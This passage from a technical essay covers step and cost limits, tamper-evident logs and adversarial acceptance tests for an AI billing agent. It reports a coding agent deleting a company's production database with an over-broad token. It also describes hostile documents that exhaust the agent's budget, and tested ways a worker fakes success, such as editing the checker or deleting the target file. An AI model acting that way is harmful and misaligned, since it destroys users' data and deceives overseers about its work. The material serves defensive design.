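The operator can calculate the cost ceiling before the run. Suppose the controller limits each prompt to 20,000 tokens and each reply to 2,000, and may retry a failed model call once. The vendor charges $5 per million tokens for prompts and $25 per million for replies, so the most expensive call costs

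20,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.15.

With 24 steps and two calls per step, the ceiling is 48 × $0.15 = $7.20. A case that takes five steps, with prompts that grow from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, would cost about 14 cents. The ceiling is about 50 times the usual cost, so it is fine for authorizing one case but a poor basis for a monthly budget. An operator who wants a lower ceiling can set a spending cap of, say, $1, but a few long cases will then end in a declared failure.

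The promise about processes also affects how the controller waits. If it keeps a process open while a manager decides, 160 waiting requests will occupy 160 processes for up to four hours. The controller should save the run to disk, release the process and start another when the manager answers or the deadline passes.

### What an auditor needs

For each run, the auditor needs the end state, the rule that triggered it, the count or time when it did, and the limit in the settings. If the entry reads "BUDGET_SPENT, step 12 of 12", she can check it against the rows for the individual steps. The tester should also make two rules apply at once, for example by pressing stop during step 12, and confirm that the record shows the rule that comes first in the fixed order.

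The record is useful only if nobody can change it unnoticed. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, each row contains a hash of the row before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if anyone alters the data. If somebody edits step 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored with step 6.

This leaves the last row unprotected, because no later row contains its fingerprint. That row also records the end state, so a dishonest person would most want to change it. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all the fingerprints. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the last fingerprint where neither the agent nor its operators can change it, such as with an outside auditor.

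The verification program from Bhardwaj and colleagues reports separately on whether the fingerprints agree, whether the last one matches the outside copy, and whether every attempt is accounted for. If it cannot carry out a check, it exits with an error, so missing evidence doesn't count as a pass. Someone has to run such a program on real logs because the theorem about the chain of fingerprints can be correct while the software fails to write the chain, as happened for four of their releases.

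Changing a row breaks the chain, so the controller must remove personal details before it writes the row. For the same reason, the company cannot delete single rows, but it can delete a run's entire record when the retention period ends.

### A statement for the customer

The company could print this on the page where customers report an overcharge:

> **What happens after you report an overcharge**
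>
> An automated assistant will compare your invoice with your contract. By 5 p.m. on the next working day, we will email you to say either that our checks show your invoice is now right, and how much we have credited, if anything, or that we could not finish automatically, and why. If we could not finish, we will also tell you whether a credit has reached your account, or that we don't know yet. A colleague will then take over and reply within five working days, and we will send no payment reminders for this invoice until then. The assistant and our checks can make mistakes, so if a credit looks wrong, you can tell us and a person will look at it. If you have heard nothing by the 5 p.m. deadline, we have broken this promise, and you can call us and quote your invoice number.

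The statement leaves out the 12 steps because the customer cannot count them. She can check the time, and she knows from the last paragraph that silence is a breach. The wording "Our checks show" is deliberate because success in the bounded guarantee means only that the check passed.

The promise that a colleague will handle a failed case within five working days depends on staffing, and no proof about the controller covers it. The company should check how many failed cases its staff can handle in a week before printing that promise.

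### What the guarantee leaves out

Even with the conditions against trivial failure, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will correct the invoice, because the budget can run out every time. It also doesn't ensure that the work is correct when the check is wrong, a risk that grows with the number of attempts.

A step limit also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do no harm before reaching it. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS, according to its founder. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and one call to the company's cloud provider. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, some of which could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect a car.

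Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes a deletion that even a one-step budget would have allowed, and what might have prevented it. The agent was working in a test environment, but it used an access token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required. The cloud provider did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. A narrower token, a confirmation step or a separate backup would each have limited the damage.

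Limits on harm therefore have to apply to actions. If the billing agent's controller refuses a second credit for the same case and requires a manager's approval for any credit over $100, the agent can issue at most one wrong credit per case, of up to $100, on its own. This limit is also a safety property, and the controller can enforce it just as it enforces the step limit.

Even a careful defence usually limits harm without ruling it out. Wu and colleagues prove a bound for LoopHarness, a set of controls around an agent that works through many tasks without supervision. Under their assumptions, the expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is at most

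B + m − 1 + m/δ

however long the agent runs. B is the number of suspicious irreversible actions at which the controller stops the loop, and m is the most irreversible actions the agent can take in one pass. Some unauthorized actions look legitimate to every fixed rule, and δ is the smallest chance that a reviewing model notices a pass containing one. With B = 3, m = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound is five. That is much better than a number that grows with every pass, but five wrong transfers could still be a disaster. The result also depends on δ, which is a fact about a model and so needs measuring.

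### How an attacker can force a failure

Anyone who controls what the agent reads can try to make it fail. A customer could attach a document that leads the model to reread the contract until the budget runs out at step 12. The controller would then stop and report BUDGET_SPENT, as promised, even if the attack made every run fail.

Stricter defences can make this easier. LoopHarness keeps a risk score that can no longer fall once certain rule violations have occurred, so an attacker can't wait for it to drop. But when Wu and colleagues tested how this permanent score affected availability, the full completion rate was 0 per cent. They conclude that an authorized person must be able to clear the score for a particular purpose. Until someone does, one hostile document could block a lot of legitimate work.

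The guarantee also limits each case but not the number of cases. An attacker who submits 500 false complaints can cost the company up to $3,600 in model charges at the ceiling above. If each failure takes a colleague six minutes, the attack also creates 50 hours of work and delays honest customers. The company can limit automatic cases per account per day and give each account its own place in the queue, so that the attacker's failures don't use up everyone else's time.

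### A system that never finished

A builder could respond to all these risks by adding more checks, and *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with very strict ones. One agent edits code, another reviews the result and a third coordinates them, but only a component called the State Gateway can mark work as complete. It accepts a report only if the report's identifiers match the current task, the exact version of the code and the agent that received the job. The system must also confirm that the timer that starts new work has paused before a job can count as complete.

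The researchers used 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults reported on GitHub. They gave LoopSkill and two simpler systems 1,800 seconds for each task, then ran hidden tests on the code each system produced. Two of the 60 runs produced no valid score.

| System | Code that passed the hidden tests | Jobs formally completed |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | Not applicable |
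| A coding agent and a reviewer | 11 of 19 | Not applicable |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

LoopSkill completed none of its jobs, although its code was correct in seven of them. In the billing agent's case, the customer would have received the correct credit along with a message saying the company could not finish the job.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the 19 failures by the reason the system recorded. In eight, the report did not match the code in the form the Gateway required. Six occurred while the system was setting up the job or identifying the agent. In three, there was never confirmation that a message had arrived, and in two, an agent broke a start-up or access rule.

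Their explanation is that the language model had too much clerical work, because it had to copy long identifiers, choose the right one of several fingerprints and fill in forms with exact field names. Each check was reasonable, but a job had to pass all of them. If an agent gets each of 20 such entries right 90 per cent of the time, it will get all 20 right in only 12 per cent of jobs. The researchers recommend keeping the checks and letting ordinary code fill in the forms. The billing agent's controller already does this for the idempotency key, which it creates and attaches to the credit request.

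The study is weak evidence about how common the problem is. The researchers planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, so they call it exploratory. The gap in working code between LoopSkill and the agent with a reviewer is only four tasks and could be chance. Thirty minutes may also be too short for a system designed for long projects. Chance is a less likely explanation for the absence of any completions in 19 jobs, since even a system that completed 15 per cent of its jobs would rarely complete none in 19. But the study did not measure how many wrong completions the strict checks prevented, so it cannot show whether they were worthwhile.

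Declared failures may make it too easy for a system to be useless and still keep its promises, but they at least make a failure rate of 100 per cent visible. Because each run had ended with a recorded reason, the researchers could see that eight failures involved the same kind of form and propose a repair.

If runs have no deadline, a company can't tell exactly how often its agent fails, or always why. Suppose it opens 1,000 cases, and after a month 900 have succeeded, 60 have failed and 40 are still running. The final success rate could be anything from 90 to 94 per cent, and the log contains no reason why the 40 haven't finished. With a deadline, all 1,000 cases have an outcome by the next working day, and the company can start with the most common failure. This helps only if somebody reads the figures and acts on them.

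### Acceptance tests with scripted components

To test the guarantee, the company should replace the unpredictable parts of the system with scripts written to misbehave. A real model might finish every test before reaching the step limit, but a scripted one can reach it every time. Each test should also fail if someone removes the guard it checks.

| Scripted component | What the script does | Required result | Guard to remove |
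|---|---|---|---|
| A model that never finishes | Requests the contract in every reply | BUDGET_SPENT after exactly 12 queries | The comparison of k with N |
| A model that always claims success | Replies that the invoice is correct, and does nothing else | The check rejects the work, and the run never ends in SUCCESS | The success check |
| A tool that hangs | Accepts a credit request and never answers that request or any other | OUTCOME_UNKNOWN within 260 seconds | The timeout on tool calls |
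| A crash mid-run | Kills the controller in step 7 and restarts it | At most 12 queries in total, with the original deadline | The saved step count |
| A person who never answers | Ignores the request for approval | NO_ANSWER after four hours, with the invoice on hold for a colleague | The manager's deadline |

In the first test, the scripted model should count the queries itself. If the tester relied on the controller's log, a fault in the controller's counting could hide the extra queries.

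Bhardwaj and colleagues tested four ways a worker might fake success: only announcing that it had finished, editing the checking program, adding a settings file to change which tests would run, and deleting the file it was supposed to repair. None worked. The engine's design stopped the first three, but the deletion failed only where the check required the file to exist, so every check needs its own test for missing work.

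The hanging tool needs two versions, one in which the billing system issues the credit before it stops responding and one in which it stops responding without issuing the credit. The controller cannot distinguish the two, so the customer should get the same message in both. The crash test should run many times, crashing the controller at a different point each time, including just before and just after it saves the count. In one run, the controller should not restart, to check that the outside program records CONTROLLER_FAULT.

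The tester can avoid a four-hour wait in the last test by giving the controller a simulated clock and moving it forward. This checks the controller's logic but not the real timer, so the suite also needs a run with a real clock and a deadline of a few seconds.

The tester should then combine the delays in a single run that uses all its steps, with every reply as long as the rules allow and every call answered just before its timeout. The run should also need an extension, which the manager grants in the last minute. If the run takes longer than 4 hours 9 minutes, the calculation is missing a delay.

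A controller that can only fail could pass all five tests in the table, so the suite also needs a script that corrects the invoice properly and must end in SUCCESS. Bhardwaj and colleagues take the same precaution when measuring the attempt limit. Their program reports no results until one run has succeeded and another has stopped for lack of progress. Otherwise, a program that ran nothing could show perfect agreement between zero predicted and zero observed attempts.

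The stand-ins also have to be as strict as the real systems. One of the researchers' tests, for a program that installs software, used a fake Python installation that accepted every request. Many real ones refuse that kind of install, so the test passed but the program failed for users. A fake billing system that ignores idempotency keys would similarly hide a double credit.

### Removing a guard to test the tests

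Deleting guards on purpose is a form of mutation testing, in which a tester introduces faults into a program and checks whether its tests fail. When Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote out the rules of their graph scheduler, they found that its termination argument relied on three guards, only one of which had a test. The other two worked, but a programmer could have deleted either without causing a test to fail.

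They also searched their 2,811 tests for ones that could pass with nothing to check, and found 14. Three of these checked security rules, such as "no tool accepts a file path", and still passed after the researchers stopped the software from registering any tools. A test of the billing agent's log has the same weakness if it checks that every recorded run has an end state but not that the log contains any runs.

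Removing a guard can also make a test run forever, which is easy to mistake for a slow computer. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend giving each damaged version a time limit and recording timeouts separately from passes and failures. A test of the step limit can end sooner, because the scripted model can fail it as soon as it receives a thirteenth query.

Searching the code with a tool such as IAL-Scan does not replace these tests, because it cannot show whether a limit takes effect.

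### The share of the budget that runs use

Bhardwaj and colleagues define bound utilization as the number of attempts used divided by the number allowed. If we count steps instead of attempts, a billing agent run that finishes in five of its 12 allowed steps has a utilization of 0.42. A ratio above 1 should be impossible, so if one appears, either the limit or the counting has failed.

The ratio also indicates how much production logs can show about whether the limit works. The researchers' four commercial agents had a ratio of 0.25 in every run, and those runs would have looked the same if the limit had not worked. Only the scripted workers with too much work to finish within the limit tested it, and their ratio stopped at exactly 1.0.

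If many of the billing agent's runs end at 1.0, the operator should look at the reasons. The budget may be too small, the agent may be stalling, or somebody may be sending it documents designed to waste steps.

### Why success needs sampling and the limit needs proof

The company can estimate how often the agent succeeds only by running it on many invoices. Suppose 300 runs all succeed. If the true failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of this is

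(1 − f)³⁰⁰

which is 5 per cent when f is about 1 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most about 1 per cent. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, so showing a rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

If 12 of the 300 runs fail, the observed rate is 4 per cent and the true rate is probably between 2.3 and 6.9 per cent. These figures apply only to invoices like the ones in the sample. Running one invoice 300 times reveals little about other invoices, and 300 old invoices may not represent next month's.

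The same method works for false successes, but a person has to do the checking. If a colleague examines 300 randomly chosen successes and finds no wrong credit, the share of wrong credits among reported successes is probably below 1 per cent. The automatic check cannot measure this share, because it has already passed all 300.

Sampling is a poor way to establish that runs stay within the step limit. If none of 300 sampled runs exceeded 12 steps, the company could conclude only that fewer than about 1 per cent of runs will. At 2,000 runs a day, that still allows about 20 breaches daily. An attacker can also choose an input that breaks the limit, even one that would never turn up in a random sample.

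The proof has no such gap, but it applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold, and the worst-case tests are designed to break those assumptions. Some of them concern physical machines, such as how quickly an operating system kills a process. Tests can support these assumptions but not prove them, so the company can be more confident of "at most 12 steps" than of "within 240 seconds".

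A new model or a changed prompt affects only the success rate, so the worst-case test results remain valid. A change to the controller, its settings or a library it uses means repeating the worst-case tests, even if the agent succeeds as often as before.
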